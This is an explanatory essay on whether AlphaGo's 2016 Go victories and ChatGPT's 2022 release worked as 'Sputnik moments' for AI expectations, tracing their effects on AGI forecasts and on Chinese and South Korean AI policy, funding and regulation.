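# AlphaGo in 2016 and ChatGPT in 2022 as "Sputnik moments" for AI expectations

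## What were the two events, and what is a "Sputnik moment"?

Two artificial intelligence (AI) systems, AlphaGo and ChatGPT, changed what governments, researchers and ordinary people expected of AI. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in a televised match in Seoul. In November 2022, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests on almost any subject. Commentators have called both events "Sputnik moments", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in October 1957 alarmed the United States.

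AlphaGo made a deep impression in East Asia, where Go matters most, but it did far less than ChatGPT to persuade people that a machine might soon do most of what a human mind does. People usually attribute this difference to the range of tasks ChatGPT could handle, its availability to the public, or the money companies stood to make or lose.

### Go, and why computers played it badly

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A stone stays in place unless the opponent captures it by surrounding it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. People can learn the rules in a few minutes but need years to play well. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes dedicated Go schools in China, Korea and Japan, where the best professionals are stars and live well on prize money.

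A classic chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the resulting positions. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. Both steps are harder in Go. The board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which makes 3^361 arrangements, or roughly 10^172. Only about one in a hundred is legal, but that still leaves vastly more positions than chess has. Positions are also harder to score. A chess program can make a fair first guess at who is winning by counting pieces, but in Go all stones are alike, and a stone's value may depend on others on the far side of the board. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) name the same two obstacles in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the DeepMind paper that introduced AlphaGo.

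Go programs improved a lot after 2006, when programmers began to judge positions by playing out many random continuations from them. According to Plaat, the programs then stayed around the level of a strong amateur for years, and experts thought grandmaster play was at least a decade away. DeepMind's staff also say that experts expected it to take another decade, which makes their own achievement look greater. But Plaat, who had worked on game-playing programs since student days and was not part of the AlphaGo team, gives the same account, so the surprise was probably real. Still, an expert could be wrong by ten years about Go and have no reason to change a forecast about anything else.

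AlphaGo combined search based on random sampling with neural networks that DeepMind trained first on human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs.

### The three matches

| Date | Opponent | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, European champion | London | AlphaGo won 5–0 |
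| 9–15 March 2016 | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles | Seoul | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| 23–27 May 2017 | Ke Jie, world number one | Wuzhen, China | AlphaGo won 3–0 |

The first match took place behind closed doors, and DeepMind announced the result only in January 2016, along with the paper. Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* dates AlphaGo's arrival in "the world spotlight" to that month. Most Go players were unimpressed. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, a retrospective written from the players' side, recalls that some doubted Fan Hui's strength and suggested that years of living and competing in Europe had weakened his game. After studying the five games, Lee said he was unsure only whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) wrote that he had expected "an easy victory" and had taken the match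 for a casual experiment. AlphaGo had kept training since it played Fan Hui, and nobody outside DeepMind could see how much stronger it had become.

AlphaGo won the match in Seoul by taking the first three games. Lee won the fourth on 13 March, with a 78th move that commentators called brilliant and that AlphaGo answered badly. He resigned the fifth after 280 moves. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, his running log of the match, DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2016) calls the outcome "a major milestone for artificial intelligence". The news report *Google computer wins final game against S. Korean Go master* (2016) says DeepMind had promoted AlphaGo as a new form of AI, capable of "intuitive" thought and with wide uses in the real world.

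Ke Jie of China, the best player in the world, was 19 when he lost all three of his games to AlphaGo in Wuzhen, in the east of the country. South Korea's champion had also lost to AlphaGo at home fourteen months earlier, in 2016. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported on the last day of the Wuzhen match that DeepMind was retiring AlphaGo from play against humans.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a text. A model that does this well enough can do many different jobs, as long as someone can describe them in words. For example, the same model can translate a letter, explain a tax rule or look for a bug in computer code.

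OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". According to the launch post, OpenAI (2022), the company took a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and trained it further on people's rankings of its answers so that it could hold a conversation. Much of the post lists faults. ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, could fail a question in one wording and pass it in another, and gave answers that were too long. The post does not claim human-level or general intelligence.

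Launch-day publicity does not explain why ChatGPT was the bigger shock. The launch was a minor event inside OpenAI. In an account reproduced by Willison (2023), many employees did not notice it, and the highest bet in an office pool on first-week users was 100,000, a tenth of what the chatbot reached in five days. OpenAI talked about its program's mistakes, even though it would attempt almost anything, whereas DeepMind had talked about intuition and wide application when its program could only play Go.

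GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023, and paying ChatGPT users could try it immediately. This makes the effect of ChatGPT alone hard to measure, because a survey from the autumn of 2023 reflects the response to both releases, and no one can cleanly separate the two.

In both cases, the ability existed before it shocked the public, and much of what changed in March 2016 and November 2022 was how many people saw what the machines could do. AlphaGo had beaten a professional five months before the Seoul match. GPT-3.5 existed for most of a year before the public could use it as a chatbot, and some outsiders had been paying to use its predecessor, GPT-3, since 2020.

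### AGI, HLMI and timeline forecasts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, works in one domain. AlphaGo, for example, could not play chess or write a letter. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term "AGI" in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind.

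The border between narrow and general AI is vague. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) mentions a workshop where a dozen AGI specialists tried to devise tests to distinguish the two and reached no definite conclusion. With no clear border, people disagree about whether any given system is a step towards AGI.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define more precisely than AGI is usually defined. The world has HLMI when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than AGI. A machine that could do any office job, but at twice a clerk's wage, might well count as AGI but would not count as HLMI. Someone can therefore consistently expect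 AGI many years before HLMI, so it is a mistake to compare a date for one with a date for the other.

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when AGI or HLMI will arrive, usually given as the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. That year can change a lot even if forecasters remain uncertain.

### Sputnik moments, with and without a rival

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The launch frightened many Americans, who had assumed that their country led in technology. The US government responded by putting money into science and education and creating a new space agency, NASA. A "Sputnik moment" has since come to mean a public demonstration by a rival that makes a country, or a field of research, see itself as behind and act on it. Hassabis, whose side won the first game in Seoul, compared the win to the moon landing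 instead. DW's *Computer 1, human 0 in Go match* (2016) quotes his tweet, "We landed on the moon."

Goertzel had applied the comparison to AI well before AlphaGo. In 2010 he was seeking money for OpenCog, his open-source project to build AGI. Goertzel (2010), in *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly Toward Beneficial Human-Level AGI?*, estimated that he needed $25 million for a team of about thirty to work for five years in the United States. He expected the team to produce an "AGI toddler", a robot or animated child that could respond sensibly when someone asked it to build something surprising out of blocks. He knew people who could afford this, but they would consult an AI expert at the local university, who would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away, and they would not read his 900-page book arguing otherwise. He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik" moment, a demonstration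 striking enough to do for AGI what Sputnik had done for space flight, but he recognized that building the demonstration would itself require funding.

The *AGI Sputnik Moment* wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, traces the phrase to a 2011 interview with Goertzel, but the blog post is from October 2010. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt formally defined an AGI Sputnik moment as an achievement that makes useful human-level AGI in the short to medium term "broadly evident to the public and policy makers". They used the term in an argument about banning AGI research. After such a moment, they thought, some countries might prohibit the research, but others would see the benefits and continue, and the technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate. They thought a ban was no more likely before the moment, because governments would struggle to separate AGI research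 from the narrow AI that their banks and armies already relied on. The one exception they allowed was a demonstration that turned out to be largely an illusion, with severe technical obstacles remaining before full AGI, which might leave time for a treaty.

A Sputnik moment in Goertzel's sense happens when people who doubted AGI stop doubting it, whether or not they have fallen behind a rival. An event can easily be a Sputnik moment in only one of the two senses. For example, a South Korean official who watched Lee lose could decide that the country had fallen behind Google and needed an AI budget without ever thinking about AGI, which would be a Sputnik moment only in the ordinary sense.

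LessWrong's entry describes Deep Blue's win over Kasparov as "a narrow AI Sputnik moment". The example seems to be the wiki's own, though Goertzel and Pitt also distinguish narrow AI from AGI, and give search engines and trading software as examples of narrow AI. By that distinction, AlphaGo's win looks like the same kind of event as Deep Blue's, in a harder game, unless people learned something from its methods about intelligence outside Go.

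### Three effects that people run together

A "Sputnik moment" for AI can refer to a change in state strategy (what governments plan, fund and reorganise), in researchers' timeline forecasts, or in public and market expectations, which show up in opinion polls, investment and share prices. Writers often shift between these meanings, but an event can have any of these effects without the others.

A government can spend heavily on AI for factories, hospitals and weapons because a foreign company is ahead, even if none of its officials thinks AGI is near. Researchers can change their forecasts because of a technical paper that the public never hears about. Those who had worked with GPT-3 had more than two years to do so before ChatGPT came out. Investors can sell shares in a search company because a chatbot threatens its advertising, without having any opinion about AGI.

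Plaat reports that in the months after AlphaGo, AI researchers everywhere received invitations to lecture, audiences asked them whether computers had finally become intelligent, and many start-ups appeared. This is good evidence that the public and the markets took notice, but we can't tell from it whether the lecturers had changed their own minds about when human-level AI would come. The distinction is even clearer with Goertzel, who was already convinced and wanted a Sputnik moment entirely for other people.

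The effects also influence one another, which makes them harder to measure. For example, a researcher may move a forecast earlier because a chatbot may attract enough investment in AI to speed up progress, even if the chatbot itself is little evidence about general intelligence.

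## How did AlphaGo and then ChatGPT change China's AI policy?

People who call AlphaGo a Sputnik moment usually have China in mind. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the "2017 plan"), which aimed to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese engineers were already working on a national AI programme on the day Lee Sedol lost his first game to AlphaGo in Seoul, so that match cannot have given them the idea, though it probably helped them get the government's attention. Many writers still treat the Go matches as the cause of the 2017 plan, which came out sixteen months after Lee's defeat and less than two months after Ke Jie's.

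China already had an AI policy when ChatGPT was released, and ChatGPT changed the policy's focus. Within five months, the country's leaders were promoting "general AI", which the 2017 plan hardly mentions. Specialists still disagree about whether the leaders meant AGI.

### What the 2017 plan asked for

The plan has three deadlines, which appear as follows in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version by a group of China specialists.

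| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Be the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was then about $150 billion. The 2020 target alone required the core industry to grow tenfold in three years, according to a calculation in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) based on a research firm's estimate of the industry's size in 2017.

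The State Council's plan partly fits the ordinary sense of a Sputnik moment, because it admits that China is behind. It says the country lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it calls AI a new focus of international competition. But it also gives reasons that have little to do with any rival: the economy needed new sources of growth, the population was ageing, and the state wanted better public services and better means of watching for unrest. The opening section, which explains why China needs a plan, does not mention AlphaGo or Google. This omission is little evidence of whether AlphaGo influenced the plan, since the State Council was unlikely to credit an American company's publicity event with inspiring national policy.

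### The evidence that AlphaGo was the cause

Most versions of the claim go back to two professors who had advised the government on AI. Paul Mozur of the New York Times reported a conversation with them in July 2017, without naming them. According to Quartz, they said the Go defeats had "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. An article published the following month by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) reports them saying that the games galvanised politicians to invest, and adds that they helped to shape the plan. Ding reports that they called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their AI strategy at once. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) takes the Sputnik comparison from the New York Times.

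The four accounts differ a good deal in strength, but they all rest on one source, so they don't show that the claim has wide support. The source is a good one because the two professors worked on the plan and could know what officials were saying in private. But nobody can check which meetings they attended or when they joined the work. Advisers whose field has just become a national priority may also prefer a dramatic account to one about committee work.

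The best-known version comes from Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher turned venture capitalist, whose book *AI Superpowers* (2018) did much to spread the idea. He writes that the five games in Seoul drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers and that China "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight. He also notes that the government issued its plan less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game. He watched this from an office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, and is a good witness to the mood among investors and company founders there. He is less useful on the State Council, because he gives only the order of events and does not describe what happened inside the government. Even he says the excitement did not quite match America's reaction to Sputnik.

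The timing suggests that the Wuzhen match didn't cause the plan. Ke Jie lost his last game on 27 May 2017, and the plan is marked as completed on 8 July, six weeks later. A government could add a paragraph or bring forward an announcement in that time, but it couldn't consult dozens of experts, agree on tasks for every major ministry and settle industrial targets up to 2030. If a Go match started the plan, it must have been the earlier one in Seoul.

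The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of the Wuzhen match. Axios calls this Beijing's usual response and describes it as a way to hide the champion's humiliation. If so, officials cared about the result, which gives the professors' view some support. But a government that wanted to use the match to win public support for a big programme, as Washington used Sputnik, would have had good reason to let people watch. China also blocked Google's search engine, so the censors may have been more concerned about Google's sponsorship of the match than about the game.

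### Work that was already under way

Lee Sedol lost his first game to AlphaGo on the afternoon of 9 March 2016, while China's legislature and its advisory body were holding their annual meetings in Beijing. Reporters from the newspaper Science and Technology Daily asked delegates about the result. Their article, *围棋人机大战* (高, 张 and colleagues, 2016), is probably the best single piece of evidence about where the plan came from. One delegate, Pan Yunhe, was a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that advises the government on technology. He laughed that the result showed AI had got stronger, then said the Academy was already launching an "AI 2.0" plan to seize the technological high ground of the era.

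He cannot have been describing a response to a game that had finished that afternoon. The draft of the 13th Five-Year Plan, China's economic programme for 2016 to 2020, had also been written before the match. The reporters noted that it called for the commercial use of AI in every field and for making AI a new source of growth.

AlphaGo may still have prompted AI 2.0, because DeepMind had announced the victory over Fan Hui in January 2016. But a national academy would then have started a programme within six weeks of a result that most Go players dismissed. Planning may also have begun earlier. In 2020 a group of Chinese AI researchers, many of whom had worked on the 2017 plan, published a paper about it in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China’s New Generation of AI* (2020) reports that the paper dates the plan 2015–2030. If planning did start in 2015,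 it started before anyone outside DeepMind knew much about AlphaGo. The date range is weak evidence, though, and may only refer to 2015 policies on which the plan builds.

China had AI policies before the State Council's AI plan of 2017, and Ding counts the belief that Chinese AI planning began with that plan among the "myths" about the subject. In 2015 the State Council issued guidance on "Internet Plus", a campaign to bring the internet into traditional industries, and AI was one of its themes. A three-year AI plan, *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*, followed in 2016 to carry out this guidance. Its goals for 2018 were for Chinese AI to keep pace with the rest of the world, lead in some applications, and have a market in the order of 100 billion yuan. The 2017 plan cites this programme as part of the foundation China already had. Ding also lists several other documents from the same period, including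 a robotics plan of April 2016 and a plan for emerging industries that ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks.

AI 2.0 matters more than the rest of Ding's list because the 2017 plan seems to have developed directly from it. On 1 September 2016 the Academy founded an expert committee for the project. Fudan University's notice about the meeting, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), records that the Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned the Academy to write a medium- and long-term strategy for leading in AI by 2030. The goal and deadline that made headlines in July 2017 were therefore already in the drafters' instructions nearly nine months before Ke Jie played AlphaGo.

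The contents match as well. Pan Yunhe set out the case for the project in an article of December 2016, and Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, recommends five lines of research:

- turning big data into usable knowledge
- the "crowd intelligence" of many people and machines connected over the internet
- "cross-media" systems that combine text, images, sound and video
- hybrids of human and machine intelligence
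- autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles

The experts who met in September had planned around much the same five areas. All five reappear in the State Council's targets for 2020, though the English translation uses "swarm" instead of "crowd". Pan also defines AI 2.0 as "the new generation of AI", and the State Council named its plan "New Generation".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The State Council issues its Internet Plus guidance |
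| 9 March 2016 | Lee Sedol loses his first game; Pan Yunhe tells reporters that the Academy is launching AI 2.0 |
| July 2016 | The government announces 15 science "megaprojects" for 2030, without AI |
| 1 September 2016 | The Academy's experts meet to draft an AI strategy to 2030 |
| February 2017 | AI 2.0 becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| 23–27 May 2017 | Ke Jie loses to AlphaGo in Wuzhen |
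| 8 July 2017 | The State Council completes the 2017 plan |
| 20 July 2017 | The State Council publishes it |

The strongest evidence that AlphaGo did not change minds at once is the list of megaprojects, the government's flagship research programmes, which come with substantial funding. In July 2016, four months after the match in Seoul, the government announced fifteen of them, including quantum communication, cyberspace security and brain science, but not AI. Perhaps the list was already closed by March, but a government that saw the match as a Sputnik moment would probably have reopened it.

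Officials gave AI a place in February 2017 that they had denied it in July 2016. This is the best argument for giving AlphaGo some of the credit, since the match was the most famous AI event of 2016. Pan used AlphaGo as an illustration that every official would recognise, describing how its win shocked the media and drew worldwide attention, and citing it again as an example of machines turning data into knowledge. But when he explains why China needs AI 2.0, he names four other causes: the spread of networks and sensors, demand from industry and cities, new research goals, and the growth of data. Other governments were also publishing AI strategies in this period, and Ding finds that Chinese planners paid particular attention to the American one.

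The professors may well have been right that politicians took notice of AI because of Go, but the plan did not begin there. Without AlphaGo, China would probably still have published a national AI strategy within a year or two, because the Academy was going to write one anyway. It might have come from a ministry instead of the State Council, and with less funding. Nobody can test that guess, but it fits the dates better than the usual story does.

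### How much of the investment boom did AlphaGo explain?

People also cite investment as evidence. Chinese companies received 11% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48% in 2017, when the United States received 38%. The figures come from Singer and Sheehan (2025), *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a history from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

China's share of AI funding rose even though funding in the rest of the world also grew. In a 2018 lecture to senior Chinese legislators, published in English as Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu put worldwide investment in AI at $15.2 billion in 2017, up 141% from the year before. If these totals and the Carnegie percentages cover the same deals, Chinese start-ups raised about $0.7 billion in 2016 and $7.3 billion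 in 2017, roughly ten times as much, while funding in the rest of the world grew by about 40%.

The timing does not fit AlphaGo, however. Kai-Fu Lee remembers a fever breaking out overnight, but China received only 11% of the funding in 2016, even though more than nine months of the year remained after the Seoul match. Investors take time to find companies and agree terms, so a delay of some months would be natural. Lee himself credits the government, and writes that by 2017 investors "had already responded to that call", meaning the 2017 plan. But the State Council published the plan on 20 July, more than halfway through the year, so at least some of the deals in the 48% must have been signed before then.

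Other factors were also drawing money into AI. Face-recognition software had begun to beat people on standard tests by 2015, and the Chinese state was an obvious buyer. Ding reports that China gained more AI companies and more AI investment in 2014 to 2016 than in all earlier years combined, so the boom was well under way before most of its investors had heard of DeepMind. The state also had a large system of venture funds, which Singer and Sheehan say it had been building since 2005. They count an average of 238 new government funds a year between 2013 and 2018. In their view, the 2017 plan directed existing funds toward AI rather than creating new financial mechanisms.

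AlphaGo showed investors that deep learning worked and that officials and customers would be interested in it, which must have made some deals easier. But that alone doesn't explain a tenfold rise in one year, and the face-recognition business and state funding both look like bigger causes.

### A national plan for specialised AI

AlphaGo may have enlarged China's AI ambitions, but it did little to turn them towards general intelligence. In his 2016 article, Pan wrote that machines might surpass people in specialised fields, but that for general intelligence this was "unlikely to occur in the next 60 years". He wrote this nine months after the match in Seoul, with the match in mind, and he had a strong incentive to sound excited because the article urged the government to spend more on AI.

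Tan took the same position in a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which runs China's legislature between its annual sessions. He divided AI into specialised and general kinds, and listed AlphaGo as specialised, along with face recognition and programs that diagnose skin cancer. He said general AI was still in its starting phase and had a long way to go. He called human-level machine intelligence the field's grand ultimate goal, but warned that unrealistic goals had caused several of its past downturns and advised setting targets in reasonable stages.

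The 2017 plan had also concentrated on specialised AI. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Heide finds that the plan and the documents after it rarely mention general systems. According to Singer and Sheehan, China's leaders at the time thought of AI as a set of specific applications, such as facial recognition, speech recognition and automated factories. They expected to compete in AI as they had in 5G telephone networks, with state support for an industry whose products they could already picture.

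In Goertzel's terms, China had a Sputnik moment about its rivals but not about AGI. Officials who read Pan or listened to Tan learned that a foreign company was ahead in a useful technology. If they wondered whether AlphaGo was a step towards a machine that could do everything, their own experts told them not to expect one in their lifetimes.

### After ChatGPT

By 2022, unlike in 2016, many in the Communist Party believed that China had caught up with the United States in AI, and perhaps passed it in some areas. Chinese companies dominated the world market for face recognition, and the government felt secure enough to spend two years tightening control over technology firms. ChatGPT upset this belief, which made it a Sputnik moment in the ordinary sense. Singer and Sheehan write that the chatbot showed China had fallen behind American developers despite years of heavy investment.

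China's top leaders responded quickly. In late April 2023 the Politburo, the party's 24-member leadership body, published a summary, or readout, of one of its meetings. The readout called for attention to developing general AI and preventing risks, and for an "innovation ecosystem" to support the technology. Heide notes that no Politburo readout had promoted general AI before. The passage on AI was a single sentence, but officials across China study readouts closely for instructions.

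The city government of Beijing, where many of the country's leading AI companies are based, acted on it within weeks by publishing a set of measures to promote general AI and a plan for partnerships with industry. By Heide's account, these were much more specific about the technology than the 2017 plan had been. Developers of large models needed more computing power, a need described as urgent in one of the documents, so the city planned to pool and subsidise capacity from the cloud company Aliyun and a local supercomputing centre, and to borrow more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. It set up a "data partnership" with nine founding members to supply text and other training material. It also promised to support research on reasoning, AI agents, and routes to general AI other than large language models. The measures include work on "intent alignment", which means getting a model to do what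 its users want.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reacted differently at first, publishing draft rules for generative AI (AI that produces text or images) in the same month as the Politburo meeting. The draft would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and everything their models produced, which no developer of a language model could do. Scholars held meetings and wrote articles proposing changes, while Baidu, which had just released a limited version of its own chatbot, lobbied in private. The final version of July 2023 adopted many of their suggestions. It was still burdensome, but companies could see how to comply. The government also postponed its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

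No such dispute followed AlphaGo, partly because a program that only plays Go can't produce anything that offends the party. In 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology led the work, and the internet regulator had a marginal role. Chatbots can produce text on any subject, including politics, so in 2023 the censors were involved from the start. The economic planning ministry then gained influence as a counterweight to them. It was the second to sign the final rules, after the internet regulator, and Chinese officials treat the order of signatures as a ranking.

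ChatGPT was only part of the reason for the softer rules. Economic growth had dropped to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. Protests against the pandemic lockdowns had broken out within days of ChatGPT's release. The United States had also restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, which looked at the time like a threat to the whole industry. A government under this strain might have gone easier on its technology companies even without ChatGPT. Singer and Sheehan treat the technological shock and the bad economy as joint causes and offer no way to separate them. The turn to general AI is easier to attribute to ChatGPT, because slow growth is a reason to help every industry and doesn't explain why the Politburo suddenly singled out general AI.

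### Which event moved Beijing faster?

One could compare the two shocks by how long the leadership took to study AI after each. The Politburo occasionally holds a "study session", at which an expert lectures its members and the general secretary gives a speech. It has held two on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. The first came 31 months after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, and the second 29 months after the release of ChatGPT.

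The near tie is better evidence about study sessions than about the shocks. Both sessions took place when the leadership had something to be pleased with. In 2018 it had a new national plan, and in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled the best American ones. If the second session was a response to a particular system, that system was far more likely to be DeepSeek's than ChatGPT, which had been out since 2022.

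China's first formal steps came faster after ChatGPT than after AlphaGo. AI joined the list of megaprojects eleven months after the Seoul match, and the State Council published its plan after sixteen. After ChatGPT, the Politburo mentioned general AI in a meeting readout within five months, and binding national rules came in less than eight. Some of that speed came from experience, since by 2022 China had ministries, funds and regulators that already dealt with AI. A sentence in a readout is also much easier to produce than a plan with targets for the next thirteen years. ChatGPT led to no new national strategy on the scale of the 2017 plan in the two years that followed. The closest thing was "AI+", a campaign to spread AI through traditional industries, which Singer and Sheehan still described in July 2025 as a rallying cry with no division of duties among ministries.

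### Is AGI now a goal of the Chinese state?

Much of the argument depends on how to translate 通用人工智能, the term the Politburo used in 2023. Heide explains that translators render it as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context. A general-purpose system might only need to be able to summarise a contract and answer a customer's complaint, which ChatGPT could already do in 2023, while AGI would have to be far more capable.

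The state-run newspaper Economic Daily quoted the Politburo's sentence and defined the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A system with autonomy and creativity sounds like more than a versatile chatbot. Heide takes the readout and the Beijing measures together as a clear shift towards the kind of technology that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing. The city's support for research on agents and on alternatives to language models fits this reading, since a government that only wanted factories and offices to use chatbots would not need either.

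Several specialists debated the April 2025 study session in DigiChina's *Forum*. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the leadership's language had changed. The official report of the session does not mention language models, general-purpose AI or AGI. The party's chosen lecturer, Zheng Nanning, researched computer vision and pattern recognition, fields that were not booming at the time. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought the leaders saw a competition that China could win by using AI throughout the economy, without racing to AGI. As evidence, she noted that after ChatGPT the government worked on market reform and wider access to computing power and data, rather than putting its main resources behind a few chosen AGI developers.

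Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute disagreed, at least in part. She found Chinese policymakers "tacitly supportive" of AGI, provided it was economically useful and had basic safeguards, and expected them to both promote and regulate it. Some outsiders, by contrast, assume that the party would never allow a superhuman machine it could not control. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argued that Chinese leaders increasingly believed the United States meant to reach AGI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage, and that they probably saw falling behind as a threat to China's existence.

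Costigan describes a government that would welcome AGI if it came, and Loke describes one that doesn't organise its policy around getting there. The two camps' views are compatible, and together they probably describe China's position in 2025 fairly well. If AGI had become a state goal in 2023, top leaders should have used the term more often as models improved. Instead, the Politburo used it in April 2023, when Chinese developers were well behind, and left it out of the report of a session devoted to AI two years later, when those developers had nearly caught up.

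Toner cautions that a readout is written for outsiders and that the leaders may talk differently among themselves. Spending is harder to disguise, and a government set on AGI would probably choose a few laboratories and give them most of its scarce chips. The city of Beijing took a small step in that direction with its plan to give local model developers priority on pooled computing power, but Loke saw no sign of a national version.

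## How did AlphaGo and then ChatGPT change South Korea's AI policy?

South Korea reacted to AlphaGo much faster than China did. On 17 March 2016, eight days after Lee Sedol's first defeat and two days after the last game, the science ministry announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $840 million, on AI research over five years. But eight days is too little time to design a five-year research programme, and a researcher at a state institute later calculated that the government would probably have spent about three-quarters of the money anyway.

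ChatGPT's effect is harder to determine. South Korea's AI budget grew enormously after 2022, but most of the growth came in 2025 and 2026, when officials could cite more recent shocks.

### The trillion-won announcement

The government planned to fund large "flagship" research projects, while private companies set up a research institute near Seoul. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* lists six companies that agreed to join: Samsung, LG Electronics, Hyundai Motor, the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT, and Naver, which runs the country's top web portal. Each planned to invest about 3 billion won, for a total of about 18 billion won, less than 2% of what the state was promising.

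According to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*, the ministry called the institute a "pivot" for the country's AI research and promised to fund its core projects once the companies had founded it. President Park Geun-hye announced a council of 20 civil servants and industry experts to coordinate research. She said the country had to innovate faster, in AI and other areas, to build new industries and create jobs.

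Much of this was in preparation before the match ended. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* describes a meeting that the trade ministry held on 14 March, with one game still to play. The science ministry was already planning to support the institute, which was to open in the first half of the year, and had decided to speed up its work. A state agency had also estimated that South Korean AI was 2.6 years behind that of the leading countries.

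Researchers had also been asking for a national policy. Kim Byung-woon (2016), in *인공지능 동향분석과 국가차원 정책제언*, called for long-term basic research, new laws and better coordination of AI policy. Kim submitted the paper on 15 February, three weeks before Lee Sedol played AlphaGo and less than three weeks after DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat. The paper surveys several countries' policies, so Kim probably started it before the news about Fan Hui. AlphaGo therefore probably brought the policy announcement forward and made it bigger, as it may have done in China.

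### How much of the money was new

Lee Dong-wook works at the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning, which advises the government on research spending. His conference paper *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구* gives the government's 2016 AI research budget as 135.2 billion won. Assuming growth of about 5% a year, he projected total spending of 744.1 billion won over the five years to 2020. Subtracting this from the promised trillion won leaves 255.9 billion, which he rounds to 260 billion.

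The size of the increase depends on the baseline. Without the 2016 budget, the pledge leaves 864.8 billion won for the next four years, or about 216 billion a year. That is 60% more than the government was spending in 2016, but only 42% more than the 152 billion a year that Lee Dong-wook expected it to spend in those four years anyway. Compared with Lee's projection, the pledge added about 64 billion won a year, roughly $54 million, which was a substantial increase for a research field but much less than the trillion-won total.

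The existing budget also gave surprisingly little to machine learning, the field AlphaGo came from. In 2016, brain science and engineering received 47.6 billion won, over a third of the total, while machine learning received 2.9 billion, or about 2%. When Lee Dong-wook asked experts to rank the core technologies by importance, they put machine learning first. There was therefore a good case for changing how the money was divided as well as for increasing the budget.

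He also reports that ministries and companies competed for the new funds, and that some relabelled existing projects as AI. In August 2016 the government chose AI as one of five growth areas for its national strategic projects and gave it a 768 billion won programme. That sum may well overlap with the trillion won, so adding the two could count some money twice.

### What Koreans were afraid of

Koreans called the defeat the "AlphaGo shock". *Now it's personal*, a 2017 South China Morning Post article, describes newspaper headlines about the "horrifying evolution" of AI and quotes the Go correspondent of a leading Seoul daily on the mood after a loss: "Last night was very gloomy. Many people drank alcohol."

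The best direct evidence of how ordinary people felt is *Us vs. Them* (Oh et al., 2017), which reports interviews with 22 people about how they had experienced the match and how their view of AI had changed. Participants tended to talk about AlphaGo as an "other", as though it were comparable to a human being, and dreaded that it might come back as a threat to human existence. The interviews show that some people had this fear, but 22 participants are too few to show how common it was in a country of about 50 million. Participants may also have dreaded a machine that surpasses people without predicting one.

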